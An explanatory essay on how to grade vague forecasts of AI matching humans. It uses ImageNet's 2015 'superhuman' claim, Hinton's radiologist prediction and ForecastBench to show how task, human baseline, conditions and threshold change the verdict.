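# How to resolve vague forecasts of AI capability when benchmark scores pass humans but robustness failures remain

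## What it means to resolve a forecast, and why "matches human vision" is hard to settle

Resolving a forecast means deciding whether it came true, failed, partly came true or cannot be judged. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often hard to resolve because many predict "human-level" performance without specifying a test or which people to compare against. The forecast that machines will "match human vision" by a given date is typical. It is useful to study because something very like it seemed to come true in 2015, and people still disagree about whether it did.

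In February 2015, four Microsoft researchers reported that their image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, had an error rate of 4.94% on a test called ImageNet, where the reported human rate was 5.1% (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*). In the company's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel wrote that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at the task. Press coverage followed under headlines such as VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google*. Both articles included the researchers' caveat that a better score on this one dataset did not mean machine vision had overtaken human vision at recognizing objects in general. Jian Sun, one of the four, said that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers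 sometimes get this wrong, but that computers are better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart.

The argument continued, mostly over what a score of 4.94% means. A textbook chapter from the same year, Engineering LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, called it misleading to think of such systems as having better-than-human vision. Stanford's 2024 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still listed image classification as a task on which AI had passed the human baseline in 2015. Karlsson disputed this in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*.

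### What ImageNet measures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its yearly competition, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories, including accordions and more than a hundred breeds of dog. In the version that the Microsoft team used, a system learned from about 1.2 million images and then had to label 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers kept secret. Marking every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each image has a single official label. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and the picture alone doesn't show which one the label names. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the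 five guesses matches the official label.

With an error rate of 4.94%, the Microsoft system missed about 4,940 of the 100,000 images. It beat the human figure by 0.16 percentage points, and that figure came from one trained annotator who worked through a sample. The test covers naming objects in still photographs, but not counting them, following them as they move or working out what is happening in a scene. Engineering LibreTexts adds that pictures from the open web may not resemble those in practical use, and that the five-guess rule is quite artificial.

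### From a vague claim to a verdict

The ImageNet challenge is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks appeal to people resolving forecasts because they give a number. To use one, somebody must first operationalize the vague claim, which means replacing it with something observable, such as "a published system will have a top-5 error below 5.1% on the ImageNet test set." This operationalization is one reading of "machines will match human vision", meaning one of many definite claims the forecaster could have meant.

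A precise resolution rule can still give the wrong answer to the question people thought they were answering. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm a launch. North Korea launched a missile, but the Department never confirmed it, so the question resolved "no." A question titled "Will machines match human vision?" that resolves by an ImageNet threshold carries the opposite risk, since it can resolve "yes" while computers still confuse sheep and cows.

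The resolver is the person, panel or rule that decides how a forecast resolves. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the company decides the final resolution of every competition question at its sole discretion, and it may also find a question ambiguous or annul it. Metaculus advises question writers to make the title and wording match the resolution conditions, but the human-vision title above does not match its conditions.

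A score also depends on the harness, which forecasts seldom mention. This is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, shows how much a harness can involve. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, a copy of the program that it can run, a budget of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and a way of condensing its earlier work when a run outgrows the amount of text it can handle at once. In 2026 the best systems could not finish the hardest tasks within about a billion tokens. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, guessed that they would with a larger budget, though he was very unsure. Whether AI can do a task may therefore depend on the budget.

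The testing procedure also mattered for image classifiers in 2015, though it was simpler. On the 50,000 validation images, a separate set for checking progress, the best single network of He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 7.38% when they averaged its answers over ten crops of each picture. The same network's error fell to 5.71% when they averaged over many overlapping windows at several image sizes. They reached 4.94% on the test set by combining six networks. Only the combination beat the human error rate of 5.1%, so a forecast about "a neural network" and a forecast about "a system" could have resolved differently on the same day.

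### Passing people and saturating a test

Benchmark saturation and AI surpassing humans are separate findings, though reports on AI progress often treat them as the same. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top-performing models apart. The leading scores must be statistically alike and near the ceiling, which in practice means the highest level observed. The paper uses "stagnation" for cases where the scores are alike but not yet near the ceiling. Its definition of saturation does not use human performance, partly because good human scores are often missing or inconsistent.

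Their saturation index measures how tightly the top scores cluster. It is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. The index runs from near 0, when the scores are far apart, to 1, when they are level, and 0.7 or more counts as high. For the standard error of a single score s on a test of n items, they use √(s(1−s)/√n). The textbook formula has n in place of √n, and the change keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison.

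Suppose people score 90% on a test of 10,000 items. If the five best systems range from 91% to 98%, all of them beat people, but the index is about 0.008 and the test still separates the systems well. If they range from 94% to 95%, the index is about 0.91 and the test is saturated. If they range from 40% to 41%, the index is about 0.98 even though every system is far worse than people, and this may only mean that progress has stalled.

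On ImageNet, models passed the human figure before the benchmark saturated. When the Microsoft system passed it, the leading systems' scores still differed widely, and Google's GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, had an error of 6.66%. Akhtar and colleagues note that most new models now score near the ceiling. Saturation is therefore weak evidence about how models compare with people. It may mean that a task is solved, if the benchmark was a valid test of it, but a claim to have matched humans needs a human baseline, which is the score of particular people under stated conditions.

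Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had a high or very high saturation index. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, and the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reports that tests intended to stay hard for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, designed to be difficult for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, counts GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, as a success because it lasted about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025. Burnham also argues, fairly, that a saturated benchmark is still worth having because it shows what systems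 can now do. But a benchmark picked today for a 2031 forecast will probably stop separating the leading systems long before the forecast falls due.

### What a passing score can leave out

A system can outperform people on a benchmark and still fail at things people find trivial, because the benchmark includes few or none of them. Three kinds of failure recur in arguments over machine vision.

Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data a system was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. For example, a classifier that learned scorpions from photographs might have to name a 3D-rendered robot scorpion. Russakovsky and colleagues found that GoogLeNet struggled with pictures like this one, and with sketches, plush toys and the shadow of a child on a swing, while their main human annotator made no such mistakes. In a sample of 1,500 images, these cases accounted for about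 six of GoogLeNet's errors, or 0.4 percentage points of its error rate. A weakness this rare barely changes the overall score, but it could decide the result of a test made up entirely of sketches. A shortfall like this, which appears only when inputs differ from those of the standard test, is called a robustness gap.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a system gets it wrong. For example, a classifier may correctly name the object in a photograph but misidentify it in an altered copy that looks identical to a person. According to Engineering LibreTexts, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that such a copy existed for every image in their sample. Chance almost never produces these images, so an ordinary test set contains next to none, and a classifier can score well despite being vulnerable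 to them. People disagree about whether a failure that requires an attacker should count against "matching human vision".

Models can also fail on details, or on visual tasks that most people learn as children, such as reading an analog clock, even without an attacker or an unfamiliar style of picture. The same Stanford HAI report that records an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad puts the best model's accuracy at reading these clocks at 50.6%, compared with about 90% for people. The clock figure dates from spring 2026, and scores have been moving fast, so a resolver should look for a newer one before relying on it.

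### Why the choice of reading matters

A resolver's choice among readings of a forecast directly affects the forecaster's score. A common measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that 0 is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster's record is the average over all questions. Someone who gave a forecast an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no.

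Now suppose this person had given an 80% chance to "machines will match human vision by March 2015." The evidence at that date supports different verdicts depending on how the forecast is read.

| Reading | Evidence in early 2015 | Verdict | Score of an 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system has a lower top-5 error on ImageNet than the reported human 5.1% | 4.94%, from six networks combined | Yes | 0.04 |
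| A single network does so | 5.71% for the best one, on validation images | No | 0.64 |
| Machines recognize everyday objects as reliably as people do | He and colleagues themselves report obvious errors in cases trivial for humans | No | 0.64 |

The difference of 0.60 is very large compared with typical differences in forecasting skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives an average Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and 0.103 for the best AI systems on the same leaderboard, a gap of 0.017. Over a record of 35 questions, changing a single verdict from yes to no worsens the average score of a forecaster who gave that question 80% by about the same amount (0.60 ÷ 35).

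A disputed verdict matters most to confident forecasters. For any probability f above one half, the difference between the Brier scores under the two verdicts is 2f − 1, which is zero at 50%, 0.60 at 80% and 0.90 at 95%. The forecaster who scores worse may have understood the technology just as well. For example, two forecasters in 2014 might both expect a classifier to beat the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet within the year and still sometimes mistake a sheep for a cow. One takes "match human vision" to mean the ImageNet score and says 80%, while the other takes it to mean seeing in general and says 20%. Although they expect the same results, one will score 0.04 and the other 0.64.

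## Working out what a vague forecast claimed

If two forecasters expect the same results but get different scores, their forecasts left out too much. Few people write out a full claim, so the resolver has to reconstruct one. The first step is to find the original wording, where it appeared and its date. Retellings often make a forecast bolder, and the resolver can't work out the deadline for "within five years" without knowing when the forecast was made.

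The resolver then fills in six blanks:

1. Which task? Naming objects in photographs, reading X-rays and driving in rain all use vision.
2. Which people? An ordinary adult, a trained specialist and the best specialist in the world set very different marks.
3. Which conditions? These include time limits, tools, computing power, the number of attempts, and how far the inputs resemble what the system learned from.
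4. What threshold? "Match" could mean an equal average score, a difference too small to rule out chance, or no more serious mistakes than people make.
5. One system or many? A single program may have to do everything, or a different program may do each part.
6. By when? This covers the date and also what has to have happened by then, such as a published result or a product in use.

For each blank, the resolver copies the forecaster's answer if there is one. Otherwise, the resolver lists every answer that a sensible listener could have had in mind when the forecast was made. Each consistent combination of answers is a reading.

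A single unstated condition can decide whether a forecast was true, even when the forecast looks precise. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded his own AI predictions for 2017. He had given an 80% chance that the best median score across a set of Atari video games would end the year between 300% and 500%, on a scale where 100% is a professional game tester. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. His forecast didn't mention a limit on computing power, and a limit near 2016 levels would have made it false. Brundage marked it true and explained the problem.

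We can rule out any reading that contradicts the forecast's wording or that had already come true when the forecaster spoke. For example, someone who said in 2016 that machines would match human vision by 2026 can't have meant the human baseline on ImageNet, because a Microsoft team had beaten it in 2015.

### Five readings of "match human vision"

With the date left out, the claim can still be read in at least five ways. Under each reading, the deadline is whatever date the forecast gives, and a public demonstration by then is enough.

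| Reading | Task | People | Conditions | Threshold | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the ImageNet baseline | Name the object in a web photograph, with five guesses | One trained annotator | The standard test images | Error below 5.1% | One, or several combined |
| Recognizes objects as reliably as people do | Name everyday objects | Ordinary adults | Photographs, sketches, toys, odd angles, bad light | No more errors than people on any kind of image | One |
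| Sees what people see at a glance | Count, follow movement, read a clock, describe a scene | Ordinary adults | Pictures and video, with no special preparation for each task | As accurate as people on every task | One |
| Matches specialists on their own images | Read X-rays, inspect welds, grade fruit | Trained workers in each field | Images from ordinary working days | As accurate as a typical specialist | One for each field |
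| Could replace human sight in any job | Everything workers use their eyes for | Competent workers | Whole shifts, including people trying to fool the system | Good enough to run without a human check | One or many |

These readings can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A collection of programs might match radiologists and weld inspectors while none of the programs could recognize a sketch of a cat, which would make the specialist reading true and the everyday-objects reading false. The word "could" in the last row limits that reading to what the machine can do. Whether a machine has replaced a worker also depends on cost, law and what else the worker does.

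If every remaining reading leads to the same verdict, the resolver doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, the resolver can prefer one reading on any of four common grounds, but someone who already knows the outcome can abuse all of them.

### Choosing among readings

The literal words of a forecast are useful because anyone can check them and they don't change after the event. Using them also holds forecasters to what they chose to say. But vague words can be read in many ways. A resolver who wants a "yes" can pick the easiest task that counts as "vision", while one who wants a "no" can take the word to cover everything eyes are good for and look for a single failure.

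The forecaster's evident intent can help settle what the wording leaves open. Forecasters usually give reasons and examples, or are arguing for something, and these show what they had in mind. Intent is easy to invent later, so the evidence for it should date from the time of the forecast. For most of the predictions, Brundage's review has a passage headed "What I meant", which mostly quotes his original post. One case was still unclear. He had predicted progress in the video game StarCraft through deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples), and had added that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual competition to use it. The program in fourth place did. The top-three finish could have been the test or only an illustration, and Brundage treated it as the test and marked himself wrong. Resolving such doubts against the forecaster is a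 good habit for people grading themselves, but a critic grading somebody else should lean in the forecaster's favor.

What the audience understood matters because people act on what they hear. If students avoid a profession after hearing a forecast, it is fair to ask whether the forecast came true as they understood it. Speakers can also foresee how an audience will interpret a dramatic claim, and can correct misunderstandings. But audiences differ, so a resolver can nearly always find a listener whose interpretation proved false. Judging forecasts by what audiences understood can also mean blaming a forecaster for a headline somebody else wrote.

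Speakers sometimes say later which reading of their forecast they accept. They know best what they meant, and an admission that makes them look worse is especially credible. An explanation that makes the forecast look correct deserves much less weight, because the speaker now knows what happened. Critics can also misuse admissions by treating a general apology as proof that the speaker made the boldest version of the claim.

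A sensible approach is to start with the forecast's wording, then fill any gaps using the reasons given at the time, and use later statements mainly when they work against the forecaster. If the audience understood the forecast differently, the resolver can grade that interpretation separately. It helps to choose an interpretation before looking up the outcome, or to ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to choose. This is hardly possible with a famous forecast, so the honest course is to grade every interpretation that remains plausible and publish all the results.

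### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might be ten. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls that two other prominent AI researchers shared the stage and neither objected.

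Retellings have since changed the claim. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes it as a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists can do. Hinton's own words fill only three of the six blanks: the people (radiologists), the threshold ("better") and the deadline (late 2021 or, with the hedge, late 2026). He did not name a task, conditions or a number of systems. His reason was that deep learning would get far more experience than a doctor. This suggests the task was interpreting images, since a program can learn from more scans than anyone could look at in a career.

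Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists implies a separate forecast about staffing, since it makes little sense unless hospitals will need fewer radiologists by the time trainees qualify. Gans thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict how well machines would read scans, but not how many radiologists hospitals would need. Machines could read scans better than doctors without making doctors redundant, because radiologists also oversee examinations, advise other doctors and teach. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa's estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. The staffing claim would also take longer to test. A radiology resident who wrote about the forecast in The New Republic in 2024 had been a college junior when Hinton made it, and was still in training eight years later.

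The four rules support different readings here. The literal words favour the accuracy claim. The evidence of intent is mixed. Hinton's reason was about learning from images, but he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Many listeners heard a claim about jobs. The resident in The New Republic took it to mean "my job would be obsolete by now". A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, turned it into a prediction that deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, legal requirements aside.

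Hinton has since accepted two different readings of his forecast. In May 2025, according to AuntMinnie, he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In the June interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he remembered predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", and called this a bad prediction. The second reading is harder to satisfy than "do better", since doctors might keep reading scans even if a machine reads them more accurately. It is also more credible as an admission, because it makes his forecast look worse.

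A resolver can easily switch from one reading of a forecast to another without noticing. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, summarizes Hinton's forecast as deep learning outperforming radiologists within five years, but it tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, so that demand or headcount fell. It marks the forecast "Missed" and reports that two AI models agreed in a blind check. Their agreement doesn't fix the mismatch, because headcount doesn't measure who reads scans better.

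### Grading the accuracy claim

Someone defending Hinton's forecast could point to a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

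The trial mainly measured how many cancers were found after screening had missed them. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

This is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it doesn't show that AI does better than radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. To test Hinton's claim, the trial would have needed a third group in which AI worked alone. The trial also covered only one kind of image. Its result fits what Hinton said in 2016 less well than what he said in 2025, that AI and radiologists would work together.

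A better source on how AI alone performs on varied scans is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of deliberately difficult cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. The first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), had 50 CT, MRI and X-ray cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, and the best of five leading models about 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a new Google model scored 51%, ahead of the trainees' 45%.

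The 2026 version has 200 cases. The best models almost equal the radiologists on accuracy, but the main score also depends on confidence, as The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is confidently right on 60% of cases and confidently wrong on the rest would get 400 of the 2,000 points. If it instead answered "I don't know" on the cases it got wrong, it would get 1,200. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

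So even the missing threshold can be filled in more than one way, and the choice affects how close AI seems to be. AI doesn't clearly win under either threshold in these results. But newer models have come out since, and a resolver applying the ten-year deadline should test the best ones available in November 2026. Hard cases also poorly represent a radiologist's ordinary work.

A much weaker claim, that some AI programs are more accurate than radiologists at a single task, is probably true. Most medical imaging programs look for one condition in one kind of image, and Gans thinks AI has done well where there is plenty of clean data. But it is hard to believe that anyone would stop training radiologists because of such a narrow advantage, so this reading fits Hinton's advice badly.

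### Grading the staffing claim

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger cites an older count, in which the workforce grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

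Some figures in this debate are about workers other than radiologists. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 radiologic technologists. Technologists carry out scans but don't interpret them, so their shortage is little evidence for or against Hinton's claim.

The growth in radiologists' jobs also doesn't show that AI reads scans badly. The population is ageing, and Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hinton attributes the growth to faster and cheaper reading, which leads hospitals to do more scans. These factors would keep radiologists employed even if a machine were more accurate.

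| Reading of Hinton's forecast | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning beats radiologists at finding some one condition | Possibly | Probably |
| Deep learning alone interprets varied scans better than radiologists | No | Not shown, though accuracy is nearly level |
| Radiologists no longer read scans | No | No |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | No | No |

The second row is the best reading of Hinton's words, since it uses his own comparison and his reason for it. The answer for 2021 is clearly "no", because the leading general models were still far behind in September 2025 and each narrow program answers only one question. The forecast therefore missed its main deadline, but it came much closer on the ten-year hedge than one would think from the employment figures.

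### What superforecasters predicted about ForecastBench

A summary can also give a forecast a meaning that the forecasters didn't intend. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked several groups when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute began its blog post on the results by saying that people expected AI to "surpass top human forecasters within the next few years", and it called superforecasters "the most bullish group". It also noted that the significance of the milestone was disputed.

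Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this account in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The piece points to the full report, where many who expected an early AI win also said that it wouldn't mean much. One reason was that, with enough attempts, a system could win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI".

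Filling in the six blanks shows how much the two claims differ. On ForecastBench, forecasters give probabilities for yes/no questions. Questions about data series, such as share prices, get half the weight, and questions from prediction platforms get the other half. The human scores come from superforecasters who answered once, in mid-2024. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The phrase "top human forecasters", by contrast, suggests people forecasting now and working in the way that suits them best.

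The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data do not rule out equality, but they do not establish it either. The institute also warned that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

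Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from two years earlier, and that systems might be copying the market prices they could see. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The copying objection is reasonable, but it applies to the human score too. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question.

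Comparing bots with people who forecast at the same time avoids the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted such systems a year earlier, now considers them close to the best human forecasters.

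AI has therefore probably matched the 2024 superforecaster score, if "match" means that the difference could be due to chance. The evidence doesn't yet show that AI beats that score, and ForecastBench has not tested AI against superforecasters who work in teams and update their forecasts. Anyone grading the February survey should use the benchmark score, because that is what the respondents were asked about. The claim that AI would "surpass top human forecasters" came from the blog post and should be graded separately.

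## Fixing the human standard of comparison

Claims that a machine has reached "human level" rely on two measurements, and the human one is usually less reliable. Running a classifier on 100,000 images is easy, but few people will label even a thousand. ImageNet's human baseline, a 5.1% error rate, came from one person.

### Where the 5.1% came from

That person was Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford lab that organized the competition. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes how he labelled the images himself to see how he compared with GoogLeNet, that year's winner.

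In the test Russakovsky and colleagues describe, the labeller saw an image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs, and picked five categories. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second labeller practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second labeller's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. Whether people were ahead of the best machine in 2014 or far behind it therefore depended on which labeller was used as the standard.

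Both of them were trained. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a rough figure for untrained people. Five people, mostly friends of the research group's staff, tried Karpathy's interface and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. They had no time limit and worked for as long as their patience lasted.

Most of Karpathy's errors came from gaps in his knowledge of the categories, so the ImageNet human baseline partly measures how well one person knew things like dog breeds. Of the 76 images he got wrong, 28 required him to tell apart similar animals, and on 18 he didn't realize that the right category was on the list. Without those 46 errors, his error rate would have been 2.0%. GoogLeNet made 102 errors, but only seven were over similar animals. More of its errors involved small or thin objects (22) and color-filtered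 photographs (13). Leaving out the seven errors over similar animals lowers its rate only to 6.3%, so Karpathy's lead grows from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

### How uncertain the figure is

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate would have been slightly different on another sample of 1,500 images. Its standard error, by the textbook formula, is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.0% to 6.2%.

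The 4.94% that He and colleagues reported in February 2015 is well inside that interval. Their system's lead of 0.16 points over Karpathy amounts to two or three images in 1,500. If the two had been equally good, the system would have led by at least this much about 39% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that machines had roughly matched this one labeller, but not that they had passed him. To tell apart two error rates this close, Karpathy would have had to label at least 70,000 images, which would have taken over 1,100 hours at his pace.

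Better evidence came later that year, when ResNet, a network from the same four Microsoft researchers, won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%, 2.7 standard errors below Karpathy's 5.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, credits ResNet as the first system to beat the human figure. An earlier system had already scored below 5.1%, but ResNet is the sounder choice because its margin is larger relative to the standard error. AI Impacts also dates the event to 2015 but relies on a score of 4.49%, from a single ResNet on the validation images. That is only about one standard error below Karpathy's score, too small a difference to establish that ResNet was more accurate than he was.

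All of this concerns luck in the choice of images, but the choice of person matters much more. The two labellers' error rates differed by 6.9 percentage points, twelve times Karpathy's standard error. We can't estimate how much people vary from one person's score, so ResNet's score shows only that a machine beat Karpathy.

### Wrong labels and several right answers

Scores also depend on the answer key, and ImageNet's has many faults. The organizers searched the web for pictures of a category and then asked people whether each picture showed it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that asking untrained people to pick from all 1,000 categories is infeasible. But someone who sees only one suggested label may accept it without thinking of a better one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feather boa labeled "quill". The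 key also has only one label per picture, even when the picture shows several of the listed objects, and some categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen. Russakovsky and colleagues found about five in their 1,500 images, or 0.3%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites a later estimate of 5.83%. For the newest estimate, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Of the mislabelled images, 4,150 show something else on ImageNet's list and 1,886 show nothing on it. A third of all the images have more than one correct label. The annotators also revised the definitions of some categories, so part of the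 rise reflects stricter standards.

Even five wrong labels in 1,500 is about twice the gap, in images, between the Microsoft system and Karpathy. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that wrong labels lowered the scores of people and machines about equally. That is doubtful for later systems, because a system trained on ImageNet can learn patterns in how its images were labeled. Beyer and colleagues tested this with pictures from the "desktop computer" category, most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A viewer who named one of the correct objects at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of the day, matched it 71.1% of the time. It had evidently learned which of the correct objects was likely to be the official label, and a person has far fewer examples to learn that from.

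The new labels from Volkov and colleagues support the same conclusion. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet, scores about 91% on both the old and new labels, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. The old labels understated the accuracy of GPT-5.4 because it had not been trained to match them, and they probably understate human accuracy for the same reason.

Careful annotators make mistakes too. When GPT-4o, an older model, disagreed with the team's trained annotators on a set of difficult images, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. Some other benchmarks avoid this problem by treating people's answers as correct by definition, which guarantees people a perfect score. Once systems are about as accurate as the people who wrote the answer key, a small difference in scores may reflect errors in the key more than a difference in ability.

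### Measuring people again

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to replace Karpathy's figure. Three of the researchers first reviewed all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 images and marked each one right or wrong. This let them replace the five-guess rule with one guess per image, for both people and machines, and accept any correct label.

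Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They practised with immediate feedback, wrote a guide to 431 categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Each labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, with access to the guide and 100 example pictures per category. Half of the images came from the original validation set, and on those they scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%.

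The best model scored 95.5%, slightly above the five people's average of 95.2%. It beat two of them but lost to the best, by a margin that chance would produce less than 4% of the time (p = 0.037). On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, all five people beat the model, which scored 95.0% against 97.0% for the weakest of them. The five were also between 3 and 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy began. By this scoring method, no machine had passed even the weakest of them that year.

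The five people tested were unusually committed, and three of them had seen the test images before, though not in the previous six months. The other two still scored higher than the best model. Picking the best of the five after the test slightly overstates human performance, just as picking the best of 72 models overstates machine performance.

That year, Beyer and colleagues had five raters judge the candidate labels for each of 24,889 validation images on which the models and the official label did not all agree. They combined these judgments into a new answer key, then scored both the official labels and the models against it. The official labels scored 90.02%, while two models scored 90.54% and 90.55%. The best models thus matched people's judgments of these images slightly better than ImageNet's own labels did. The 90.02% is not a human baseline, however, because nobody took the test.

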